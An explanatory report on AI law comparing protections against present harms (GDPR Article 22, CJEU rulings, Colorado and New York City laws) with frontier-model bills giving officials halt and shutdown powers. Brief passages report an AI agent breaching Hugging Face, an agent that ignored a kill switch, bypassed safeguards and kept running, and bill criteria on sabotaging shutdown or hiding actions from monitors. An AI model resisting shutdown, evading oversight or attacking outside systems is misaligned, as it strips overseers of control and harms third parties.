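# One AI law for present harms and catastrophic risks

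## Present harms, catastrophic risks and the options open to a legislature

The two broad aims of laws on artificial intelligence (AI) are to protect people from harms that AI systems already cause, such as a biased hiring decision or a faked sexual image of a real person, and to let a government act against a disaster involving the most capable models. The European Union pursues both aims in one act, the AI Act of 2024. The United States has no comparable federal law, and its Congress and states have mostly addressed the subjects one at a time. Whether one act can serve both aims depends largely on what the act must contain, and also on what "can" means.

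### Three kinds of harm

A present harm is one that AI systems already cause to identifiable people. Suppose a landlord uses software that scores applicants from one ethnic group lower than equally reliable applicants from another. Anyone who loses a flat because of this suffers a present harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists many others that researchers have studied, including manipulation, leaks of personal data, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. Some harms on the list, such as misinformation and the energy used in training, hurt the public as a whole more than any one person. This matters to a legislature because people usually cannot sue unless they can show that they were harmed themselves.

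Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event with mass casualties or very large damage. A statute needs a figure for this, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute to the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A simple example is a terrorist who makes a pathogen with a model's help. The threshold is low for the word "catastrophic", since it puts an event that kills 51 people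 in the same category as one that kills five million.

Existential risk is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk. In *Existential Risk* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as any threat of the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Permanently losing control to an AI system would qualify, even if people survived. One American proposal addresses such a loss of control fairly directly. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 to ban "superintelligence", which their summary defines partly as the capability to dominate humans.

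Present harms and catastrophic risks differ in more than timing. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers' use of "near-term" and "long-term" mixed four scales: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain people are about them, and how extreme they are. An issue can be near-term on one scale and long-term on another. For example, an algorithm already in use may cause injustices that lead to lasting inequality.

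Cyberattacks are hard to classify as either present harms or catastrophic risks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an agent built on its models, able to carry out multi-step tasks on its own, had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a present harm to Hugging Face. But California's definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the ways a catastrophe could happen, so the same behaviour becomes a catastrophic risk when the foreseeable damage is large enough. An attack on a power grid instead of a software company might cause that much damage.

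Kasirzadeh goes further and argues that the categories may be causally linked. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down institutions, markets and public trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. The argument rests on systems analysis and constructed scenarios, so it gives little idea of how likely this path is. But it exposes a gap in the California definition, which requires a single incident and so excludes damage that builds up over many events.

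### Rights, safeguards and powers

A statute can do three different things about these harms. It can confer a right, impose a safeguard or grant an official a power.

An enforceable right is a claim a person can bring against a named duty-holder before a body that can order a remedy. The rejected tenant has one if she can take the landlord to a court or tribunal and win compensation or a new decision.

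A safeguard is a duty on a company or other organisation that applies whether or not anyone complains. The California act consists largely of safeguards. The biggest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public may also submit reports, but they gain no right to a review or a remedy by doing so. The office "may" review their reports, while it "shall" review those from developers.

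A power lets an official give orders. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. Such a power has no effect until the official uses it, and the people in danger usually cannot make the official do so.

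A safeguard can also create a right. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that Senate negotiators wanted to pair a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI firms. A duty of care that only a regulator can enforce is just a safeguard, but it also gives injured people a right if they can sue for its breach.

A single statute is one act that contains both enforceable protections against present AI harms and powers or duties aimed at catastrophic risk. Many ambitious bills don't meet this definition. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block a release, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,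 Irwin and Ford, 2026). The liability rule could help a company that an AI agent has hacked, but it is much less clear that it would help the tenant, because her landlord chose the scoring software and used it as intended.

### Whom the rules bind, and when they apply

The developer is the firm that builds a model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on people. In the tenant's case, the landlord is the deployer and the software company is the developer, though the company may have bought its underlying model from someone else. Usage varies, and in the California act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to third parties, which developers do. It matters whom the law places duties on. In the United Kingdom, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq of a parliamentary report of September 2026, witnesses said that existing protections fell mainly on deployers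 and that the firms upstream had no duty to manage risk.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Capability is hard to define in law, so legislatures have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model (FLOP for short). California's threshold is more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, above 10^25, a tenth as many. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill before Congress, sets its thresholds in dollars, at over $100 million of computing to train the system and, if the operator offers it to others, at least $500 million of revenue from it in the previous year.

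All these tests are proxies, and they can become outdated. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that companies were getting more of their gains from "reasoning", in which a model does extra computation while it answers a question. A threshold based on training does not count that extra computation. California's act, which came later, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, but not computation at the time of use.

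Rules also differ in when they apply. Testing and prior approval apply before any harm occurs. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that Hashim and colleagues compare with the SAFE draft, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Liability and remedies apply after harm has occurred. Two further bills in Crowell & Moring's survey, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let hacking victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents.

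Liability deters some harm in advance, but it requires a claimant, proof of what happened, and a defendant who can pay. Those conditions may hold when a landlord discriminates. They seem less likely to hold after a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth, and after an existential catastrophe no court would remain to hear a claim. This is the main reason proposals on catastrophic risk lean towards testing, approval and emergency orders. However, every covered developer bears the cost of such rules, including the many whose models would never have hurt anyone.

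### Four options

A legislature can address both present harms and catastrophic risks in one statute. The EU did this in two tiers, as Caputo describes. One set of duties applies to particular uses of a system, such as deciding who gets access to education, and another applies to models that pose systemic risk. In the United States, Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the framework would require Congress itself to license any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. It would also require companies to bargain with unions and to prevent "public harm". As of 28 November 2026, nobody had introduced it as a bill.

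The second option is to pass several statutes, each covering one kind of harm, technology or sector. Crowell & Moring's survey of the incoming Congress illustrates this approach, with separate proposals on frontier models, cybersecurity, data centres and workers. Caputo sees some sense in having sectoral regulators deal with discrimination in housing or the exploitation of consumers, which they understand, while a frontier law covers the dangers that only the most capable models create.

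A legislature can instead amend existing law. According to Mondaq's summary, Britain's Equality Act 2010 may not cover the developer of a discriminatory tool, and Parliament could extend it to do so. A law's form doesn't reliably show whether it fits this option. California's legislature added its frontier act to the state's existing Business and Professions Code, but the duties in the act are new.

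Finally, a legislature can pass no new law and rely on existing law and voluntary commitments. Existing law covers more than people sometimes suppose, including fraud committed with a chatbot. It offers much less protection against catastrophic risk, where voluntary commitments fill part of the gap. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report from December 2026, describes the accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump that September. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors. A company that breaks such a commitment may harm its reputation, but the accord gives an injured person nothing to enforce.

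Existing legal systems combine these options. The lawyer Jonathan Tam (Tam, in *United States*) contrasts the voluntary federal measures with binding state laws. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In a federation, federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption. A federal act that preempts broadly could leave people with fewer protections than before.

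### What "can" means

The question of whether one statute can address both present harms and catastrophic risks may be about legal coherence. The act's parts must not defeat one another, and the legislature must have the authority to pass them. A threshold of 10^26 operations would leave out most tenant-scoring software, so the act needs at least two definitions of what it covers. Secrecy rules are harder to reconcile. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, partly because they may contain security details, but a person with a discrimination claim needs the other side's records to prove it. One act can contain both rules if it clearly specifies where each applies.

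Another question may be whether officials could administer the act with the staff, skills and information they are likely to have. Caputo wondered how the EU's AI Office would allocate its scarce resources even for the preliminary task of deciding which models the law covers. Jayapal's framework lacks something more basic, a definition of "AI company".

Or the question may be whether enough legislators would vote for a single AI law. A broad bill can win more supporters, but it also involves more committees, each with a jurisdiction to defend. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A well-drafted bill may never reach a vote, even though a government with a large majority could pass an incoherent one in a week.

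### Why the question became pressing in 2026

The breach at Hugging Face gave legislators an example of an AI agent attacking an outside company. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging slower AI development, and the heads of several rival laboratories agreed with him, as WLRN reported. Trump replied two days later that the idea of AI destroying the world was a "hoax".

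In the elections of 3 November, the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027. Crowell & Moring note that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll asked about the two together, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so the figure does not measure how many were concerned about catastrophic risks rather than their electricity bills.

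By 4 December Congress had three substantial frontier AI proposals to consider: SAFE, MONITOR and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues found that all three would let the government block dangerous models and that none would preempt stronger state laws. They judged SAFE the strongest of the three and considered its timetable its biggest flaw. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

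## What a law must contain to guarantee a right against AI harm

Someone whose bank refuses her a loan because of an automated score needs a right she can enforce, since an order blocking a dangerous model's release would do little for her. A statute can create a right without giving her any means of using it.

### The six parts of an enforceable right

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The bank sends her details to a credit-scoring agency, whose software scores her 41 out of 100, and the bank refuses everyone below 50. The agency has confused her with a previous occupant of her flat, who left unpaid debts. A competent person who read the file could find the mistake in a few minutes.

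To guarantee a loan applicant a right, the law must specify who holds it, who owes the duty, what triggers the duty, what the duty-holder must do, which body enforces it, and what remedy follows. The guarantee fails if any of these is missing. If only the bank's customers hold the right, she has none, because the bank turned her down before she became a customer. If the law names no duty-holder, the bank can say it only received a score, and the credit agency can say it didn't refuse the loan. If the duty applies only to decisions made without human involvement, it may no longer apply once an employee clicks "confirm". If the law requires only "transparency", the agency can send her formulas she can't understand. Without an enforcing body, she can ask for a correction but can't compel one. And if the only remedy is a fine paid to the state, she still has no loan and her file is still inaccurate.

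The duty-holder's obligations include notifying the loan applicant, who can't use the rest of her right without notice. A letter saying that the bank "cannot offer you a loan at this time" gives her no reason to suspect a scoring error. She may blame her salary and never ask for an explanation. A right to an explanation on request is therefore too weak unless someone must first tell her that there is one to request.

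Ellen Lefley, a lawyer at the British legal charity JUSTICE, told a parliamentary committee in December 2025 that British law gives people a right to information about fully automated decisions, but no matching right when AI feeds into a process that includes a human (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025, uncorrected transcript). For example, she said, the police need not tell an arrested person whether facial recognition software contributed to the case against them. She knew of only one court case about police use of the software, and attributed this to secrecy and to the cost and difficulty of going to court. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a system does little harm.

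### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known legal right against automated decisions is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

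A company may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable protections. So Article 22 does not guarantee our applicant a loan, and a human who reconsiders her case may refuse her again.

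It was less clear who owed her the duty. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. According to Thomas Helbing's case summary, *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score wanted to know the logic behind the score and to have data erased. But SCHUFA had only produced the score, and someone else had refused the credit.

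The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The duty therefore falls on the agency as well as the lender, as the lawyer Ruth Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. In the loan example, the agency can no longer avoid the duty by arguing that it refused nobody.

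The ruling did not ban credit scoring. The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves national courts to decide the case, so it sent this one back to the court in Wiesbaden to settle whether a German exemption allowed the practice, as the law firm Michalsons notes. The word "strongly" is also open to dispute. A bank that refuses everyone below 50 plainly draws strongly on the score, but one that also considers a payslip and an interview may not. The score would then fall outside Article 22 even if it decided the outcome.

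### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered how much the agency must explain, a question SCHUFA had left open. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet to explain, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

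That court had appointed an expert to say what a proper explanation would contain. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the information was true.

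One of the CJEU's two rulings was that people may require a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets this standard, because most people could not understand them. People must be able to see which of their data the system used and how. For credit profiles, the court suggested that it could be enough to state how far different data would have changed the result.

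This would help our applicant a good deal. If the agency tells her that she would have scored 68 without the unpaid debts, she will know the data is wrong, since she has no such debts. It would help less if the data were accurate but the scoring rule were unfair, because the company chooses which changes to report and can tell her the truth about one factor without mentioning another.

Under the other ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A country can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a rule, as Austrian law did. Because an independent body reviews the disputed information, a person can contest a decision without the scoring formula becoming public.

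CK's own experience was much less encouraging. The Austrian data protection authority had ordered disclosure, and in October 2019 a federal court found, in a final and enforceable decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. But the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the company had already done enough, although it had supplied nothing further since the ruling. CK had to sue again. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the federal court, and the case then returned to Vienna. The law contained all six parts of the right, but the enforcing body still failed to deliver a remedy for a refused phone contract.

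### Whether the EU has amended Article 22

As of late October 2026, the European Commission had proposed amending Article 22, but the EU had not done so. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would shift the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under a prohibition, a lender must show that an exception covers its automated decision. If the law instead permitted such decisions on certain conditions, more of the burden might fall on the applicant to show that the lender had broken a condition.

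The change appeared to have been dropped by the spring. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text circulating in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, no longer altered the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament would begin once its members had a position of their own, so the final text was still open. The AI part of the same package had become law earlier in the year, but the GDPR changes had not.

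Britain has moved faster. Its data protection law grew out of the GDPR, but Janis Wong of the Law Society told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company no longer needs a person's consent for automated decisions and can rely on a "legitimate" basis instead.

### Colorado's two laws

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, one of the first broad American laws on high-risk AI decisions, but it never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, and the state's attorney general then confirmed, after a federal lawsuit, that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January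 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 act removed the main provision, a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The new law relies instead on notice, correction of data and human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers lending, so its six parts can be compared with those of the GDPR.

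| Part of the right | GDPR, after the two rulings | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The person whose data the system processes | The consumer, including loan applicants |
| Duty-holder | The lender, and also the scoring agency if the lender draws strongly on its score | The lender; the software's developer owes documentation to the lender |
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | An output that is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome |
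| Required act | Notice and an explanation; human intervention if the lender relies on contract or consent | Notice beforehand; a description within 30 days of a refusal; correction and human review on request |
| Enforcing body | A data protection authority or a court | The attorney general alone |
| Remedy | Disclosure, correction or erasure of data, and compensation | Penalties or other relief that the attorney general obtains |

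Colorado's trigger is better for our applicant because it covers cases where a bank employee considers the score along with other evidence, which Article 22 may not. The bank must also contact her after the refusal without waiting for her to ask, although it can give notice before the decision by a prominent public posting.

Her next steps are more limited. She may have false information corrected, such as the previous occupant's debts, but the act does not require the bank to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If her data are accurate but the software is biased, she has nothing to correct. Human review is available only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the act does not define. The bank may also withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. The CJEU requires an independent body to weigh the competing interests in such cases, but the act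 provides none.

She also can't sue for a breach. The act states twice that it creates no new private right of action. She can complain to the attorney general, who must usually give the bank 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the act's first financial year, assuming that the work across lending, hiring, housing, insurance and several other fields would need 0.4 of a full-time post, or about two days a week. The act calls its protections "consumer rights", but they are not enforceable rights, because the person who holds them can't bring a claim.

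She keeps any claim she already had under anti-discrimination law. Under the act, both the lender and the developer can be liable for discrimination, in proportion to their fault, though the developer is liable only if the lender used the software as intended. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. The new notices may also alert her to a claim she would otherwise have missed. But she must still prove discrimination, and a description of the software's role in one refusal is far from enough to prove it.

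### What safeguards add

The duty that Colorado repealed was a safeguard that would have bound the bank before anyone complained. The other common safeguards also apply before anyone complains. In an impact assessment, an organisation records whom a system could harm and what it will do about that harm. In a bias test, it compares the system's results across groups. Human oversight gives a person the job of checking the system and the authority to overrule it.

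Safeguards can catch harms that no individual could detect. Suppose a bank refuses 30% of the applicants in one group and 40% of equally reliable applicants in another. Each refused applicant receives a plausible explanation, and only someone with all the files can see the pattern. Wong told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that decisions may look fair one at a time and still be unfair collectively. Lefley also preferred prevention to redress, and recommended compulsory impact assessments for public bodies.

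But a safeguard may leave the injured person with no claim. If the bank must test its software every year and skips a year, a regulator can enforce the duty, but our applicant does not get her loan reconsidered and may never learn that the test was missed. Even a completed test may not settle whether the software is fair. The barrister Louise Hooper told the same committee that designers can build in fairness to individuals or fairness to groups, but very rarely both. For example, treating two people with identical records alike may produce unequal approval rates between groups whose records differ on average. If a law requires a "bias test" without specifying the measure, the bank can choose one that it passes.

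A company can also try to use a completed safeguard as a legal defence, for example when a bank answers a discrimination claim by producing a satisfactory audit. Colorado's new act rules this out by stating that compliance with it is no defence to a breach of other laws. The same provision would be useful in any statute that combines safeguards with rights, such as the EU AI Act, which sets duties for high-risk systems and adds a right to an explanation.

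### A reviewer who approves every score

Many laws treat a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in an otherwise automated decision, as the main protection against a machine's mistakes. Suppose the bank hires such a reviewer, shows her each applicant's score, and gives her half a minute per file. If she confirms every refusal, the bank can still truthfully say that a human made each decision.

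After SCHUFA, adding a reviewer who approves every score would probably not exempt the scoring agency from Article 22, because the reviewer still draws strongly on the score. If the bank calculates the score itself, however, no third party receives it, so the ruling's wording does not directly apply. A court would then have to decide whether the reviewer's approval turns an automated decision into a human one.

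Colorado's SB 26-189 addresses our reviewer more explicitly. "Meaningful human review" requires someone with the training and the authority to change the decision, who considers the relevant evidence available, understands the main factors behind the output, and "does not default to the system output". Our reviewer meets almost none of these requirements. But the standard applies only to a review that an applicant requests after a refusal, and the law does not require a human at the original decision. A bank can also decline to offer a review if it would be commercially unreasonable.

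It is also hard to prove that a reviewer defaults to the score. She might approve every refusal because every refusal was right. But if about 5% of the scores are wrong, a careful reviewer should reverse roughly 50 of 1,000 refusals, and a record of no reversals would strongly suggest that the reviewer isn't checking. Applicants see only their own files, so they can't make this argument unless the law requires the bank to record how often its reviewers overrule the software and lets applicants, or a regulator acting for them, obtain the figure. The right to human review depends on this record-keeping duty. Colorado requires lenders to keep the records reasonably necessary to show compliance for at least three years, but it doesn't specifically mention reversals.

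### Whether anyone carries out the audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test of audits as a safeguard, although it covers hiring and promotion, not loans. An employer that uses certain automated tools must have an independent auditor examine them for bias each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares the rates at which a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If a tool selects 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women, the women's ratio is 42 divided by 60, or 0.7. The law requires the employer to publish that ratio but sets no minimum.

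The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's own judgement, and the employer initially decides whether its tool does so. This makes compliance hard to measure from outside. A rejected candidate who finds no audit on the employer's website can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that its managers rely on the tool too little for the law to apply.

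## What authority over catastrophic AI risk consists of

A law on catastrophic risk can't let developers decide for themselves whether it covers them, as New York's hiring law lets employers do, because a single developer that wrongly exempted itself could cause a catastrophe. It must also give an official the power to stop a company before it has harmed anyone, a power that would be of little use to a rejected job candidate.

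### The seven parts of the authority

Suppose a company finds in its own tests that its newest model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps of making a dangerous pathogen. Employees already use the model, and the company plans to release it in three weeks. Before an official can intervene, the law has to specify which developers it covers, which risks count, what developers must do routinely, what triggers intervention, who decides, what that person may order, and how the developer can appeal.

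As with the loan applicant's right, a gap in any of these parts can make the others useless. If the law covers only released models, the official can do nothing for three weeks. If the company needn't share its test results, she won't know there is a reason to act. If she may act only after a harmful incident, she must wait for an outbreak. If she can fine the company but not restrict it, the company can pay the fine and release the model anyway. And if an appeal automatically suspends her order, the company can release the model before a judge rules.

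The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains all seven parts, so it is a useful standard for comparing the others. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors by 18 November. The provisions described here are from the July text. A revised version was before Congress by 4 December. If this Congress ends in January 2027 without passing the bill, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

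### Training compute as a test of coverage

Most frontier laws decide whom to cover by training compute. For a language model, a common approximation is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the 6.

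Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25, operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but less than a quarter of the 10^26 that California and the FRONTIER Act use. To cross the higher threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 83 trillion tokens. Caputo put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens in early 2025, and cited an estimate of 300 trillion for the world's whole stock. The developer could also cross the threshold by making the model larger or through later training, which California and the FRONTIER Act both count.

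A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and officials can check it against the chips and electricity the company uses. Nobody has to determine first whether the model is dangerous.

The test's weakness is that it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. If researchers find a training method that needs a quarter of the computation, a model that once took 2 × 10^26 operations will take 5 × 10^25, and the law will no longer cover it even though it is no safer. Caputo also expected many more companies to produce frontier models once capability depended less on enormous training runs. Regulators could then no longer rely on watching a few well-known companies.

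LawAI, a legal research institute, gave the usual reply in comments on a California expert group's draft report. It called compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and recommended pairing them with tests of what models can do. Officials would use the threshold to choose which models to look at, and the tests to choose which of those carry heavy duties. This spares a large but harmless model the heavier duties if it passes its tests, but it doesn't help with a small, dangerous model, which the law doesn't require anyone to test.

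Someone therefore has to keep the threshold up to date, and LawAI suggested designating an official to do so. The FRONTIER Act designates one but allows that official only to raise the thresholds, so Congress would have to pass another law if smaller models became dangerous. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is more flexible. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to update its definitions every year and would allow changes in either direction. Without these updates, the reach of its initial test, $100 million of computing at current cloud prices, would shift as prices changed. If prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computation before the law applied.

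### The 50-death and $1 billion line

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe almost exactly as California does, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The bill excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

The single-incident rule may matter more than the numerical thresholds. An agent that disables a region's hospitals in one night and kills 60 patients meets the threshold for deaths. If the same agent disables one hospital a week for ten weeks and kills six patients each time, each attack falls far short of the threshold, although the total death toll is the same. A lawyer could argue that the ten attacks form one incident, since the bill doesn't define "incident".

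The bill is vaguer about probability. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the bill attaches no percentage to those words. Routine assessments have a further benchmark, which a developer's precautions meet if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose assessors expect a model to save 10,000 lives through medical research, and see a 1% chance that it will help kill 500,000 people. The expected deaths are 5,000, so the model passes. Many people would refuse that bargain, especially if they gained nothing from the research. The benchmark works even less well for existential risk, because assessors would have to put a number on the loss of humanity's whole future before weighing the benefits against it.

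Other proposals use different criteria. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a system's unintended conduct if it kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. It also covers some conduct that has hurt nobody, such as sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding an action from a monitoring system.

Whether the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, covers a system depends on what the system can do. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released three weeks earlier, defined superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording might have banned models that companies already sell. By the launch, the test was whether a system "exceeds" human performance, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*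 (2026). A system also qualifies if it could plan the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring list further criteria, including whether a system can speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, or keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

### What developers must do routinely

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 concentrate on routine duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes their common core as a requirement that developers put safety frameworks into practice and publish them. Illinois will add annual audits from 2028. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three as the state laws closest to the FRONTIER Act's rules on transparency, auditing and incident reports. Their common core does not include a power to halt a model. A California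 official who learned of the pathogen model from the company's published report could not order the company to hold it back.

The FRONTIER Act places more duties on larger developers. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model it deploys. It must also tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it, and, every three months, summarise the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

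The very largest developers must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A developer whose framework permits the release of the pathogen model, and who then releases it, passes the audit because it followed the framework, but it should fail the verification. The verifier must report at least every six months, and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. However, people hurt in a catastrophe can sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier risks little beyond losing its licence.

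The size tests leave a gap for developers that spend heavily on AI but earn little. To count as large, a developer must have had more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over the previous three years. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending. Because both conditions apply, a laboratory that spends $20 billion on AI but has no revenue would not need a framework, audit or verification. It would be subject only to the basic reporting requirements and the emergency power.

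Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act requires developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. Developers need this ability to carry out a shutdown order, and keeping it may be harder than it sounds. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a "kill switch", bypassed several other safeguards and kept running until people intervened manually.

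### Who can halt a model

Of the measures compared here, only the federal proposals would let anyone halt a model, and they differ most in how much must happen before a halt. One of these proposals is AEGIS, a draft bill dated 29 September 2026 that Anthropic has presented to lawmakers.

| Law or bill | What triggers intervention | Who decides | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | No trigger for a halt | Nobody | None that halt a model |
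| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary of Commerce | Suspension or restriction of development, deployment or internal use |
| Anthropic's AEGIS draft | An imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | A federal judge, on evidence from the Commerce Department | A halt to the model's release |
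| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident that "has occurred" | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Any proportionate step, from suspending one account to a full shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A banned capability, or a lack of federal approval | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Refusal of approval; surrender of a banned system for destruction |

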